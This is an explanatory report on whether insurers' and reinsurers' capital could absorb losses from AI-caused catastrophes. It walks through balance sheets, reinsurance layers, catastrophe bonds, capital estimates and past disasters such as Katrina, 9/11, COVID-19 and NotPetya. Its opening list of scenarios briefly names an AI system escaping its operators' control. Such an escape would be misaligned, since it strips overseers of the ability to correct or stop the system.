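# Insurance and Reinsurance Capital Compared with Losses from AI Catastrophes

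## How a large loss reaches insurers' capital

An insurer promises to pay for a loss in exchange for a premium, a fee the buyer pays in advance. Most losses are small compared with what insurers hold, but after a hurricane or an earthquake an insurer can owe more in a week than it earns in a year. It then has to pay out of its own capital, or call on other insurers and on investors who agreed beforehand to share the cost. People have long asked how large a storm all this capital could pay for, and they have begun to ask the same about disasters caused by artificial intelligence (AI).

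The AI disasters considered here are cyberattacks that AI systems carry out or assist, the failure of an AI model or cloud service that thousands of businesses share, a pandemic that someone starts with AI's help, and an AI system that escapes its operators' control. In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warned prospective shareholders that a catastrophic AI incident could cause losses larger than insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Insurers are pulling back from AI risks of every size, which *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) treats as a problem for policymakers.

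### An insurer's balance sheet

A balance sheet compares what a company owns with what it owes. The Casualty Actuarial Society's textbook (2021) gives an insurer's balance sheet as assets = liabilities + surplus, where surplus is the American term for capital. The table shows a hypothetical property-casualty insurer, which covers property and legal liability rather than lives or health. Its proportions are roughly those of the US industry.

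| Item | $ million |
|---|---|
| Assets, mostly bonds and shares | 2,600 |
| Loss reserves: unpaid claims for events that have already happened | 800 |
| Unearned premiums: cover sold but not yet provided | 400 |
| Other debts | 400 |
| Capital (surplus): assets minus the three debts | 1,000 |

The company could not pay for a $2 billion disaster out of its $2,600 million, because most of that money is, in effect, owed to other people. The loss reserve is the insurer's estimate of what it will pay for fires, crashes and lawsuits that have already occurred, including some that nobody has reported yet. If the insurer spent its reserves on a new disaster, it could not pay those earlier claims. Reserves are usually the largest debt on an insurer's balance sheet. They came to 81.5% of capital for US insurers at the end of 2025, according to the NAIC's *U.S. Property & Casualty and Title Insurance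 Industries* (2026), an annual review from the association of state insurance regulators. The insurer also needs its unearned premiums, to refund customers who cancel and to pay the ordinary claims that the remaining customers make in the coming months.

The company in the table would have little left from this year's premiums to put toward the loss. In 2025 US insurers' premiums, after the cost of reinsurance, equalled about 77% of their capital, which would give the company some $770 million. By the NAIC's figures, claims and the cost of handling them took 66.5 cents of each premium dollar, and other expenses took 25.8 cents. That leaves a little over $50 million, and 2025 was an unusually good year. In 2022 and 2023 US insurers' claims and expenses exceeded their premiums, and only investment income kept them in profit.

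So an exceptionally large loss falls on the $1,000 million of capital. That figure somewhat overstates what is available, because reserves are estimates, and if old claims cost more than expected, capital must cover the shortfall too. Regulators also require insurers to keep a minimum amount of capital. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a plan for insuring AI agents, describes the usual standard as enough to survive a loss expected once in 200 years.

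### One loss, layer by layer

Suppose a hurricane destroys a resort and costs its owner $1 billion. The owner's policy has a deductible of $50 million, which is the part of a loss that the policyholder pays before the insurer owes anything. It also has a limit of $600 million, the most the insurer will pay. The owner therefore bears the first $50 million, the insurer owes the next $600 million, and the last $350 million comes back to the owner. (For a policy this large several insurers would normally share the limit. One company stands in for them here.)

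The insurer has in turn bought reinsurance, which PropertyCasualty360 (2017) defines as "insurance for insurers". The insurer cedes, or passes on, part of its exposure to a reinsurer along with part of the premium. Griffith Insurance Education Foundation's *Beyond the Basics* gives two of the main motives. Reinsurance can replace capital that the insurer would otherwise have to hold idle, and it steadies profits from year to year.

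Catastrophe excess-of-loss cover is the type of reinsurance that matters most for disasters. The insurer keeps its losses from an event up to a set amount, which Munich Re's *Reinsurance Glossary* calls the attachment point, and the reinsurer pays the losses above it, up to a limit. Insurers generally buy this cover for losses they expect about once in twenty years or less often, according to Verisk's *Analyzing Reinsurance Contracts*. The resort's insurer has bought $400 million of cover above an attachment point of $200 million, so it pays $200 million of the claim itself and collects the other $400 million from the reinsurer.

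Reinsurers also buy reinsurance, which is called retrocession. The buyer can pass on a fixed percentage of every claim or, as Insurance Business' *How does retrocession in reinsurance work?* explains, only the part above a threshold, as the primary insurer did. For example, a reinsurer might keep the first $200 million of its loss, while other reinsurers cover the next $100 million and catastrophe bond investors cover the $100 million after that.

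| Who pays | Which part of the loss | $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Resort owner, through the deductible | First 50 | 50 |
| Primary insurer | Next 200 | 200 |
| Reinsurer | Next 200 | 200 |
| Other reinsurers, through retrocession | Next 100 | 100 |
| Catastrophe bond investors | Next 100 | 100 |
| Resort owner, uninsured | Last 350 | 350 |
| Total | | 1,000 |

The table shows the final split, but the resort owner has a contract only with the primary insurer, which owes the full $600 million whether or not its reinsurer pays. US insurers record their reserves after subtracting what they expect reinsurers to contribute, as the Casualty Actuarial Society's textbook explains, so a reinsurer's default reduces the insurer's own capital. Reinsurance spreads a loss without shrinking it, so the companies' combined capital falls by $600 million however many of them share the bill. Swiss Re's *Growing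 stronger* (2025) puts premium growth over the past decade at 7% a year for reinsurance and 8 to 10% for retrocession.

If the resort cost $2 billion instead of $1 billion, only the last line of the table would change, rising to $1,350 million. A limit caps what insurers can lose on any one policy, so damage beyond it does not add to their losses on that policy.

Liability insurance, which pays when the policyholder has harmed someone else, works in the same way, except that the amount above the limit falls first on the company at fault and then, if that company runs out of money, on the people it harmed. This difference matters a good deal for AI. According to Sellers, Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which left the company to cover the rest. Anthropic also disclosed that it has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another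 party's losses.

### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond lets investors take the role of a reinsurer. The sponsor, the party seeking protection, is usually an insurer or reinsurer, though Wharton's *Cat Bond Primer* (2021) also lists Disney, New York's transit authority and the Republic of Chile. The sponsor sets up a separate company, called a special purpose vehicle, and signs a reinsurance contract with it. The vehicle sells bonds to investors and puts their money into safe assets, today most often funds that hold US Treasury securities. Artemis' *What is a catastrophe bond?* explains that investors receive the interest on those assets plus the premium the sponsor pays. If no qualifying disaster happens before the bond matures, typically in three to five years, investors get their money back. If one does, the vehicle sells the assets to pay the sponsor, and investors lose some or all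 of their principal.

Conversable Economist's *Catastrophe Bonds* (2018) recounts how the American Family Mutual Insurance Company wanted protection in November 2010 against very high losses from thunderstorms and tornadoes. The company set up a vehicle, Mariah Re, which raised $100 million from investors and immediately bought Treasury securities with the money.

The contract has to define a qualifying disaster. The trigger can be an event of a stated magnitude or total insured losses above a stated amount, according to the NAIC's *Insurance-Linked Securities* (2025). A magnitude is quick to check, but the payment may then differ from the sponsor's loss. Insured losses take longer to establish. FINRA's *Insurance-Linked Securities*, a guide from the US brokerage regulator, notes that a vehicle may keep investors' money for three months to two years or more past the due date while it audits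 claims.

A catastrophe bond differs from ordinary reinsurance in that the whole payout is set aside in advance. The money in the bond backs one contract, while a reinsurer uses the same capital to back many, on the reasonable assumption that they will not all require payment at once. The sponsor can therefore count on being paid as long as the collateral is sound. Of the roughly 300 bonds issued in the market's first two decades, the NAIC counts ten that lost principal, four of them because the firm guaranteeing the collateral failed. Sponsors have since abandoned that arrangement.

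This security is expensive because every dollar of cover ties up a dollar of investors' money. Investors also need an estimate of how likely a loss is. For storms and earthquakes, they get it from a few specialist modelling firms, and FINRA says rating agencies and sponsors rely heavily on these firms. Trout and colleagues see some promise in bonds for AI catastrophes, since capital markets are far larger than the insurance industry. But they point out that AI developers know much more about their systems than investors do, and that somebody would still have to do the costly work of measuring the risk. Even in cyber insurance, a more established line, they put the bonds' share of cover at only about 0.5%.

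### Economic loss and insured loss

The economic loss from an event is its total cost to society, whoever bears it. The insured loss is the part that insurers must pay under their contracts, counted once, before insurers and reinsurers divide it among themselves. The insured share is the insured loss divided by the economic loss. For the resort alone, the economic loss is $1 billion and the insured loss is $600 million, so the insured share is 60%. If the resort's staff and suppliers also lose $200 million of uninsured income, the economic loss rises to $1.2 billion and the insured share falls to 50%, although insurers still pay $600 million.

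Hurricane Andrew, which struck Florida and the Gulf Coast in 1992, caused $27 billion of damage, and insurance covered $15.5 billion of it, according to the Chicago Fed's *Catastrophe Bonds* (2018). The insured share, 57%, was high because American homeowners commonly insure against wind.

The size of a disaster's loss depends heavily on which costs are counted. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the attacks of September 11, 2001 cost about $150 billion in today's money, including lost economic output. The lives and property destroyed account for roughly $56 billion, and much of the rest came from frightened consumers changing their behaviour. Few people have insurance that covers income lost when customers stay at home. An AI disaster that mainly disrupted business and did little physical damage could therefore cause a very large economic loss but a small insured one.

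### Accumulation

If every policy has a limit, an insurer gets into trouble only when many policies produce claims at once. An insurer that covers 1,000 houses, each worth $400,000 and each with a 1% chance of burning down in a given year, should expect ten fires and $4 million of claims a year. (The real chance is far lower, but 1% keeps the arithmetic simple.) If the fires are independent, more than twenty will occur in fewer than one year in 500, so an insurer with $8 million available can almost always pay.

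If the same thousand houses were all in one dry valley, where the only danger was a wildfire with a 1% chance each year of destroying them all, average claims would still be $4 million a year. But the insurer would pay nothing in 99 years out of a hundred and $400 million in the other, so it would need fifty times as much money behind the same policies. Insurers call it accumulation when many policies are exposed to one cause.

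Catastrophe reinsurance has a limit for each event, and that limit does not grow with the number of policies hit. If the hurricane had destroyed two identical resorts with the same insurer, claims would double to $1,200 million. The reinsurer would still pay $400 million, so the insurer's own share would rise from $200 million to $800 million, four-fifths of the capital in the first table. With a third resort, its share would be $1,400 million, more than all its capital. The insurer would be insolvent, and the family with last month's house fire would have to share its remaining assets with the resort owners.

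Links between businesses that use AI are harder to see than houses in the same valley, which insurers can find on a map. Trout and colleagues report that three cloud companies supply roughly 60% of the computing that AI agents run on, and that three model developers account for over 80% of deployments, so an otherwise unrelated hospital, bank and retailer can depend on the same model. But each developer runs several families of models with different weaknesses, and most companies that build applications keep a second developer's model ready as a backup, which weakens the link. Losses can also accumulate without a technical failure, since one appeal court ruling that widens liability for AI would raise the expected claims on thousands of policies the same day. Unforeseen changes in legal doctrine helped bring the US liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s.

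## How much capital insurers and reinsurers hold in 2026

Nobody publishes a reliable total for the capital behind the world's property and liability insurance. Regulators and data firms count it for US insurers, and a few brokers, who arrange reinsurance contracts, count it for reinsurers worldwide. Both counts reached records in mid-2026, at $1.30 trillion for US property-casualty insurers and up to $800 billion for reinsurers and the investors who back reinsurance directly. Adding the two to get $2.1 trillion would count some companies twice and miss most insurers outside the United States.

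### US property-casualty insurers

US insurers held $1,266 billion of capital at the end of 2025, according to the NAIC. This figure excludes what the NAIC calls stacking, the double counting of capital when one insurer owns another. For example, if an insurer with $10 billion of capital owns one with $2 billion, the parent's $10 billion already includes the subsidiary's value, so adding the two amounts would overstate their combined capital by $2 billion.

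Verisk (2026), a data company, and the American Property Casualty Insurance Association more recently estimated insurers' capital at $1.30 trillion in mid-2026, up from $1.13 trillion a year earlier. They count private insurers based in the United States, including reinsurers and the American subsidiaries of foreign groups. They exclude foreign insurers, state funds for workplace injuries, insurers of last resort, and the federal National Flood Insurance Program. If American insurers have reinsured part of their losses from a Florida hurricane with a company in Bermuda or Munich, that company pays its share from capital not included in the $1.30 trillion.

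Between 2016 and 2025, US insurers' capital grew by 72%, but their premiums, after the cost of reinsurance, grew by 82%. As a result, insurers held slightly less capital for each dollar of premium in 2025 than in 2016.

Insurers' capital also rises and falls with financial markets. US insurers made a profit of $39 billion in 2022 but finished the year with 7% less capital because the shares they owned had lost value. Shares make up about a third of their cash and investments, and nearly half of those are shares in affiliated companies, which an insurer could not quickly sell to pay claims. An AI disaster that also caused share prices to fall would reduce insurers' capital just when they needed it to pay claims.

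### Reinsurers and outside investors

Aon, one of the largest reinsurance brokers, estimates that global reinsurer capital reached $800 billion on June 30, 2026, up $15 billion in six months (Reinsurance News, 2026). *Record $800bn reinsurance capital offers insurers growth opportunities heading into 1.1* (Jimenez-Sanchez, 2026) puts the alternative capital in that total at $144.5 billion. The other $655 billion, approximately, is traditional capital, which belongs to the reinsurers themselves.

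Aon measures the two parts differently. As Aon's *Reinsurance Market Dynamics* (2026) explains, the traditional part is the equity, or capital, that reinsurers report in their financial statements. The alternative part is the sum of the limits on investors' contracts. It takes in four kinds of contract:

- catastrophe bonds, of which $65.6 billion were outstanding at the end of June, by the count in Artemis' *Alternative capital rose 9% in H1'26 to record $147bn* (2026);
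- collateralised reinsurance, an ordinary reinsurance contract for which investors deposit the full limit in advance;
- industry loss warranties, which pay when the whole industry's losses from an event pass a set amount;
- sidecars, companies through which investors take a share of a reinsurer's premiums and claims.

Aon's total therefore mixes money set aside for particular contracts with reinsurers' equity, which many customers might call on at once.

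Gallagher Re, another broker, reports a lower total than Aon. Its *Reinsurance market report results for full year 2025* (2026) put capital at $648 billion at the end of 2025, and its *Reinsurance market report results for half year 2026* (2026) put it at $688 billion for mid-2026. The table compares these figures with Aon's. Aon's split for the end of 2025 comes from Gallin's *New highs for traditional & alternative takes global reinsurer capital to record* (2026), and Gallagher Re's comes from ProgramBusiness' *Reinsurance Capital Hits Record $648 Billion in 2025, Gallagher Re Reports* (2026).

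| Count | Traditional, $ billion | Alternative, $ billion | Total, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aon, end of 2025 | 649 | 136 | 785 |
| Gallagher Re, end of 2025 | 513 | 135 | 648 |
| Aon, mid-2026 | about 655 | 144.5 | 800 |
| Gallagher Re, mid-2026 | 541 | 147 | 688 |

Aon's and Gallagher Re's estimates for the end of 2025 differed by $137 billion, of which $136 billion was in traditional capital. The most likely explanation is that Gallagher Re counts only capital "dedicated" to reinsurance, while Aon counts the equity that reinsurers report, some of which backs other business. For a group with $30 billion of equity that does a third of its business as a primary insurer, a broad count would include all $30 billion, and a count of dedicated capital perhaps $20 billion. Insurance Business' *Reinsurers enter 2027 renewals with record capital* (2026) also describes Aon's measure as the broader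 of the two and warns against comparing them directly.

Estimates of reinsurers' capital depend heavily on what is counted. *Global reinsurance capital rises to new high of $805bn* (Gallin, 2025) reported Gallagher Re's September 2025 estimates of $768 billion for the end of 2024 and $805 billion for mid-2025. In January 2026, the broker still projected about $838 billion for the end of 2025, according to Global Reinsurance, but four months later it published $648 billion for that date. It described the new figure as an 11% increase, which implies about $584 billion for the end of 2024, compared with its earlier estimate of $768 billion. The broker had therefore changed what it counts, and its figures from before and after the change do not form one series.

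AM Best, a rating agency that specialises in insurers, puts reinsurance capital at $663 billion for 2025 and projects $705 billion for 2026, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Reinsurance capital set to hit record $705bn*. Its estimates fall between those of the two brokers.

The *Global Insurance Market Report (GIMAR)* (2025), the annual review by the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), gives a more extreme case. It puts insured losses from natural catastrophes at 42% of reinsurers' available capital in 2017 and 4% in 2024. The IAIS attributes the latest fall mainly to fuller US reporting, which added a lot of capital to the total. The fuller data cover ordinary insurers that accept some reinsurance as well as specialist reinsurers. Many of those ordinary insurers reinsure only companies in their own group. The NAIC reports that 89% of the reinsurance premiums US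 insurers took in during 2025 came from affiliates. Such reinsurance moves losses within a group without bringing in new capital.

Despite these differences, all the recent counts show capital growing. Gallagher Re told reporters in September 2026 that the market's main difficulty was no longer raising capital but finding uses for it, according to Insurance Business. ProgramBusiness reports that reinsurers paid out 51% of their 2025 earnings to shareholders through dividends and buybacks. Companies short of capital would have kept more of those earnings. A general shortage of capital therefore does not explain insurers' retreat from AI risks.

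The growth can reverse quickly, though. Aon's total fell from $675 billion to $575 billion during 2022, mostly because rising interest rates lowered the value of the bonds that reinsurers held.

### Double counting and concentration

Berkshire Hathaway, the American conglomerate, illustrates most of the problems with adding these figures together. Its American insurance companies file accounts with US regulators, so their capital is part of the $1.30 trillion. It is also one of the world's largest reinsurers, so some of the same capital belongs in a count of reinsurers' capital. Its published equity, $652 billion at the end of 2024, also backs a railway, power companies and many other businesses. Aon's figure for the traditional capital of all the world's reinsurers on that date was $600 billion, so it cannot include all of Berkshire's equity.

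The full overlap between the US count and the global reinsurance counts is hard to measure. The NAIC identifies 21 specialist reinsurers in the United States with $66.5 billion of combined capital, most of which probably also appears in the brokers' totals. The full overlap is likely to be much larger, because big groups such as Berkshire sell both insurance and reinsurance. Alternative capital belongs to outside investors, so it can be added to insurers' own capital with little risk of double counting.

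A few groups hold most of the capital. The top ten reinsurers in Atlas Magazine's ranking had $940 billion of equity in 2024, or 80% of the total for 154 companies, but that includes all of Berkshire's equity. Without Berkshire, the other nine hold $288 billion of the remaining $525 billion, or 55%. This share is also rough, because the nine include Lloyd's, a marketplace of many insurers, and groups such as Generali and Liberty Mutual that mostly sell insurance directly to the public. Gallagher Re's older count also shows that large reinsurers dominate, with those in its index holding 82% of the capital in mid-2025, according to Artemis (2025).

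Concentration matters because reinsurance connects insurers that otherwise have little to do with each other. An insurer in Texas and another in Japan may both rely on Munich Re or Swiss Re. If one of those reinsurers could not pay all its claims after an AI disaster, insurers in many countries would have to cover losses they thought they had passed on.

### An estimate for the whole world

The IAIS survey, which covers more than 90% of the world's premiums, comes closest to a worldwide count of insurers' capital. At the end of 2024, the insurers in it had $42 trillion of assets and $37 trillion of liabilities, a difference of about $5 trillion. Because both figures are rounded, the difference could be anywhere from $4 trillion to $6 trillion.

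The $5 trillion total includes life insurers, whose capital backs other obligations, such as pensions and death benefits. Reserves and similar provisions for non-life insurance make up only about 12% of insurers' liabilities in the survey. Capital also cannot move freely between the two kinds of business. A group's life and property insurers are normally separate companies, and a customer has a claim only on the company that issued the policy. The parent may rescue a failing subsidiary, but it usually has no duty to. Property-casualty capital is therefore at most $5 trillion, and probably far less.

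Premiums can be used to estimate a narrower range. Insurers worldwide collected €6.9 trillion in premiums in 2025, according to an Allianz study summarised in International Finance's *Insurance industry grew by 7.1% in 2025, observes Allianz report*. Atlas Magazine's *Global insurance market* (2026) attributes 33.8% of premiums to property-casualty insurance, which would be €2.32 trillion. That is about $2.4 trillion at the early January 2025 exchange rate and $2.7 trillion at the late December rate.

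US insurers collected $1.1 trillion in premiums before reinsurance and held $1.15 of capital per dollar of those premiums. The high estimate below assumes that insurers elsewhere hold the same ratio of capital to premiums, and the low estimate assumes half that.

| Step | Low, $ trillion | High, $ trillion |
|---|---|---|
| World property-casualty premiums, 2025 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Premiums outside the United States | 1.3 | 1.6 |
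| Capital outside the United States, at $0.57 or $1.15 per premium dollar | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| US capital, end of 2025 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| World property-casualty capital | 2.0 | 3.1 |

Property-casualty insurers and reinsurers together therefore hold about $2 trillion to $3 trillion, roughly one year's premiums. The halving in the low case is a guess, and probably too pessimistic, because non-US reinsurers alone have several hundred billion dollars, which would leave little of the $0.7 trillion for all other insurers outside the United States. Alternative capital would add about $145 billion to either end of the range.

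### The cyber insurance market

Most of this capital backs insurance for houses, cars, factories and ordinary lawsuits. Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and computer failures, is the established line closest to many AI risks. Munich Re estimated worldwide cyber premiums at about $15 billion for 2024, or only 0.6% of property-casualty premiums.

Cyber insurers cede roughly half of those premiums to reinsurers, compared with the IAIS's figure of 28% for all insurance. Primary insurers are evidently reluctant to keep cyber risk, and losses from a large attack would reach reinsurers quickly. Investors have taken on very little cyber risk. By the end of 2024, insurers had raised less than $1 billion through cyber catastrophe bonds, compared with the $65.6 billion now outstanding for all perils.

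Insurers could pay more than the $15 billion they collect in cyber premiums each year, because all of an insurer's assets back its cyber policies, up to their limits. But a $30 billion cyber loss would equal two years of global cyber premiums, and insurers would have to pay most of it from capital they hold mainly for other perils. Cyber premiums also understate insurers' exposure. The IAIS notes that some insurers still face cyber claims through silent cover, meaning policies that neither mention cyber risk nor exclude it.

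There is no similar count for AI insurance. Most supervisors who answered the IAIS's 2025 survey had found little or no evidence that insurers were considering AI risks when deciding what to cover and at what price.

### What each pool can pay for

The rows below overlap, so they have no meaningful total. The most a single event could use from each pool is far less than the full amount.

| Pool | Size and date | What it can pay for | What it cannot pay for |
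|---|---|---|---|
| US property-casualty capital | $1.30 trillion, mid-2026 (Verisk) | Claims on each company's own policies, including any silent cover for AI losses | Uninsured losses, excluded losses, or another company's claims |
| Reinsurers' own capital | $541 billion (Gallagher Re) to about $655 billion (Aon), mid-2026 | Losses that insurers have ceded, and claims on policies the reinsurers sell directly | Losses that insurers kept, or that exceed the reinsurance limit |
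| Alternative capital | $144.5 billion (Aon) to $147 billion (Gallagher Re), mid-2026 | The events defined in each contract, mostly storms and earthquakes | Cyber or AI losses, unless the contract covers them |
| World property-casualty capital, including the first two rows | Roughly $2 trillion to $3 trillion, end of 2025 | The same kinds of claims, company by company | Claims on companies that have run out of money, unless a parent or a guarantee fund steps in |
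| Capital of all insurers, including life | About $5 trillion, end of 2024 (IAIS) | For life insurers, deaths and pensions, including deaths in a pandemic | For life insurers, property damage, business interruption and liability claims |
| Cyber insurance premiums (yearly income, not capital) | About $15 billion, 2024 (Munich Re) | Cyber claims and expenses in an ordinary year | A cyber catastrophe, which would fall on the insurers' general capital |

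## What the largest insured disasters cost and did to the market

Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, is the most expensive natural disaster insurers have paid for. It cost private insurers and the US government's flood insurance programme $65 billion, or $107 billion in 2025 prices, according to Aon's *2026 Climate and Catastrophe Insight* (2026). The inflation-adjusted figure is about 8% of the capital US property-casualty insurers held in mid-2026. But smaller losses have made insurers insolvent and led the market to stop offering whole kinds of cover.

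The table compares Katrina with other record events, using Aon's figures for the natural disasters. The last column gives the insured loss divided by US insurers' capital at about that time. The Christian Science Monitor's *Hurricane Iniki Adds to Burden Of US Insurers* (1992) put that capital at about $160 billion in 1992. It was roughly $300 billion in 2001, $390 billion at the start of 2005, $740 billion in 2017, $1,030 billion in 2022 and $1,130 billion in 2025.

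| Event | Economic loss, $ billion at the time | Insured loss, $ billion at the time | Insured loss, $ billion in 2025 prices | Share of US insurers' capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Andrew, 1992 | 27 | 16 | 37 | 10% |
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | about 150 (2026 prices) | 40 | about 73 | 13% |
| Hurricane Katrina, 2005 | 125 | 65 | 107 | 10% (private insurers' part) |
| Tohoku earthquake and tsunami, Japan, 2011 | 235 | 35 | 51 | – |
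| Hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria, 2017 | 292 | 93 | 123 | 13% |
| NotPetya cyberattack, 2017 | about 10 | about 3 | about 4 | 0.4% |
| COVID-19, from 2020 | trillions | roughly 40 | roughly 50 | – |
| Hurricane Ian, 2022 | 96 | 54 | 59 | 5% |
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | 5.4 (large US companies only) | 0.5 to 1.1 | 0.5 to 1.1 | 0.1% |
| Los Angeles fires, 2025 | 58 | 41 | 41 | 4% |

These percentages overstate the damage to American insurers, because foreign reinsurers and government programmes paid part of most of the losses. The Katrina percentage is based only on the $41.1 billion of insured property losses given in Claims Journal (2011), a figure that excludes federal flood insurance. The table gives no percentage for Tohoku or COVID-19 because insurers outside the United States bore most of those claims.

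The Tohoku earthquake did far more damage than Katrina but cost insurers about half as much, because insurance covered only 15% of the damage. Insurance covered 71% of the damage from the Los Angeles fires.

Catastrophe statistics also leave out costs that would matter in an AI disaster. Swiss Re Institute's *Natural catastrophes in 2025* (2026) excludes liability and life insurance claims from its figures for insured losses and says that this understates the cost of man-made disasters. Its figures for economic losses exclude the income that suppliers lose when their customers close.

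### Hurricane Andrew

Hurricane Andrew struck south of Miami on August 24, 1992. Three weeks later The Christian Science Monitor reported $7.8 billion of insured damage, which the industry's capital could easily absorb. The final figure was about twice that, a tenth of the industry's capital. Even so, about 11 insurers became insolvent and another 30 lost a quarter of their capital, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *A.M. BestTV*. Insurance Journal's *25 Years Later* (2017) reports at least 16 failures in 1992 and 1993.

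The insurers that failed had too many policies in one place, and many of them had not known it. Florida had not had a hurricane as strong as Andrew since 1935. Insurance Journal quotes a man who recalls companies driving street by street to count the homes they insured.

The insolvent companies left nearly 25,000 claims unpaid, worth $500 million, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2007). That was about 3% of both the 790,000 claims Andrew produced and the money owed on them. Florida's guaranty fund, which raises money from the surviving insurers, took over those debts.

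Many more people had trouble buying insurance after Hurricane Andrew. According to PropertyCasualty360 (2012), Allstate told Florida's insurance commissioner within about a month that it planned to refuse to renew more than 800,000 policies, and other insurers had similar plans. The state responded by setting up a hurricane catastrophe fund. Bill Nelson, a later insurance commissioner, told UPI (2002) that Andrew would have cost $50 billion if it had hit Fort Lauderdale. In 2017 Verisk's modelling subsidiary estimated that a similar storm just south of Miami would cost insurers more than $138 billion.

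### September 11

A hurricane mostly damages property. Neil Doherty, an insurance professor, told Knowledge at Wharton that its cost is "fairly closed" because hurricanes do not usually lead to waves of lawsuits, mass deaths or large numbers of injured workers. The attacks of September 11, 2001 produced all of these. EHS Today reported a 2002 industry estimate that divided the insured loss as follows.

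| Type of claim | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Business interruption | 11.0 |
| Liability, other than aviation | 10.0 |
| Property, other than the twin towers | 6.0 |
| The twin towers | 3.5 |
| Aviation liability | 3.5 |
| Life insurance | 2.7 |
| Workers' compensation | 2.0 |
| Other | 1.5 |
| Total | 40.2 |

Property damage made up less than a quarter of the total. Business interruption and liability claims made up about 60%, and many AI disasters would produce the same kinds of claims.

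Insured losses from disasters like the September 11 attacks are hard to estimate early on. In February 2002 the usual estimate for the attacks was about $50 billion, but the Insurance Information Institute later put the loss at $32.5 billion. The figure probably fell partly because Congress limited the airlines' liability within two weeks of the attacks. Congress also created a fund that paid $7 billion to victims and their families, according to Lynch in *Twenty-Five Years After 9/11*.

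Insurers also disagreed with Silverstein Properties, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center, about whether the attack was one event or two. Silverstein had $3.55 billion of cover for each "occurrence", and two aircraft had hit two towers in a coordinated attack. The insurers had agreed to provide the cover before the final wording was settled, and the drafts in circulation treated "occurrence" differently. Lynch reports that Silverstein received $4.55 billion after six years of lawsuits. An AI model that failed in thousands of companies over several days would also raise the question of how many events had occurred, and would involve far more policies.

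Reinsurers were expected to pay about two-thirds of the insured loss, but US property-casualty insurers still lost $7 billion in 2001, their first annual loss since at least 1975.

#### The withdrawal of terrorism cover

Before the September 11 attacks, American insurers included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies without charging for it because they thought the risk was tiny, according to *Terrorism Insurance* (Hillman, 2002), testimony from an official of Congress's audit office. Afterwards, they concluded that they could not estimate how often attacks would happen or how much they would cost, and they began to withdraw this coverage.

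Reinsurers were the first to stop covering terrorism. They did not need regulators' approval to change their contracts, and many contracts expired at the beginning of January 2002, so they excluded terrorism from the new ones. That exposed primary insurers to losses they had expected to share. Primary insurers did need permission from state regulators to exclude terrorism, and 45 states had given it by February 22. Regulators were worried that insurers without reinsurance might become insolvent.

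Under the standard terrorism exclusion, an insurer would pay nothing if an attack caused $25 million of damage or 50 serious casualties. But insurers generally couldn't add the exclusion until a policy came up for renewal, which could take a year. Five states, which accounted for more than 35% of the US commercial market, had not approved it. Nearly every state also required workers' compensation insurers to cover injuries whatever the cause, and about 30 states had a similar rule for fire.

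Lenders usually require borrowers to insure a building fully, so the loss of cover delayed construction. Hillman reported that developers had delayed or cancelled some large projects, although his office could not confirm every account and considered it too early to judge the effect on the economy. The Joint Economic Committee's *Economic Perspectives on Terrorism Insurance* (2002) also found that the lack of cover was stopping some property deals.

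The US aviation authority halted all flights for safety on the morning of the 11 September 2001 attacks. Later that month, insurers gave airlines seven days' notice that they would withdraw most of their liability cover for war and terrorism. Trout and colleagues write that the loss of cover grounded commercial aviation too, but it was not the main reason aircraft stopped flying. Governments stepped in quickly enough to keep most airlines flying.

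Terrorism cover remained scarce in the United States until November 2002, when Congress required insurers to offer it and promised federal money for extreme losses.

### COVID-19

In 2020 governments around the world ordered businesses to close, and many owners claimed on their business interruption insurance. Most policies paid for lost income only if something had physically damaged the property. Many American policies also excluded viruses, under a clause insurers introduced after the 2003 SARS outbreak. When legislators in several states proposed making insurers pay anyway, insurers said they did not have enough money to do so.

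The American Property Casualty Insurance Association estimated that US businesses with 100 or fewer employees were losing between $255 billion and $431 billion a month. US property-casualty insurers together had about $800 billion of capital, enough to cover two or three months of such losses. They collected about $6 billion a month in premiums for the relevant commercial property insurance.

The association was lobbying against the proposals, and its estimate included businesses that had never bought this insurance. If only a third of small businesses had bought it, the capital would have lasted six to nine months. But insurers would then have had no capital left to pay for house fires, car crashes or the hurricane season.

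The Geneva Association, a research body that insurers fund, compared an estimated $4.5 trillion loss of global economic output in 2020 with about $30 billion a year in business interruption premiums worldwide. Insurers would have needed 150 years of those premiums to pay for that one year of losses. Premiums from unaffected places could not help much, because the pandemic closed businesses almost everywhere at once.

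Property and liability insurers reported roughly $40 billion of COVID-19 claims, many of them for cancelled events. Whether a policy covered business closures depended largely on its wording. Most American courts sided with insurers, but the UK Supreme Court ruled in January 2021 that many British policies did cover the closures. The industry stayed solvent mainly because its policies did not cover most of the pandemic's damage.

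### NotPetya and CrowdStrike

The cyber events with the best-known loss estimates caused much smaller losses. NotPetya was malicious software that Russian military hackers released in June 2017 through a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread to multinational companies, including the drugmaker Merck and the shipping company Maersk. The White House estimated the total damage at about $10 billion.

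Insurers paid about $3 billion for losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, mostly under ordinary property policies rather than cyber policies. Much of the loss came through "silent" cover, meaning that the policies neither explicitly included nor excluded cyberattacks, as had been the case with terrorism before 2001. Merck alone claimed about $1.4 billion. Its insurers argued that the attack was an act of war, which their policies excluded, but a New Jersey appeal court rejected the argument in 2023 and the remaining insurers settled in 2024.

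In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. Parametrix, a firm that insures and models cloud outages, estimated that the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover 10 to 20% of it. The share was low because many cyber policies pay for lost income only after a waiting period of several hours, and companies also had low limits or large deductibles.

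If insurers paid $1.1 billion for the outage, the top of that range, the payout equaled about 7% of a year's worldwide cyber premiums. NotPetya's insured loss would be about 20% of today's premiums. Neither event seriously strained insurers' capital, so they offer little evidence of how the market would handle a cyber loss of tens of billions of dollars.

### How insurers rebuilt their capital

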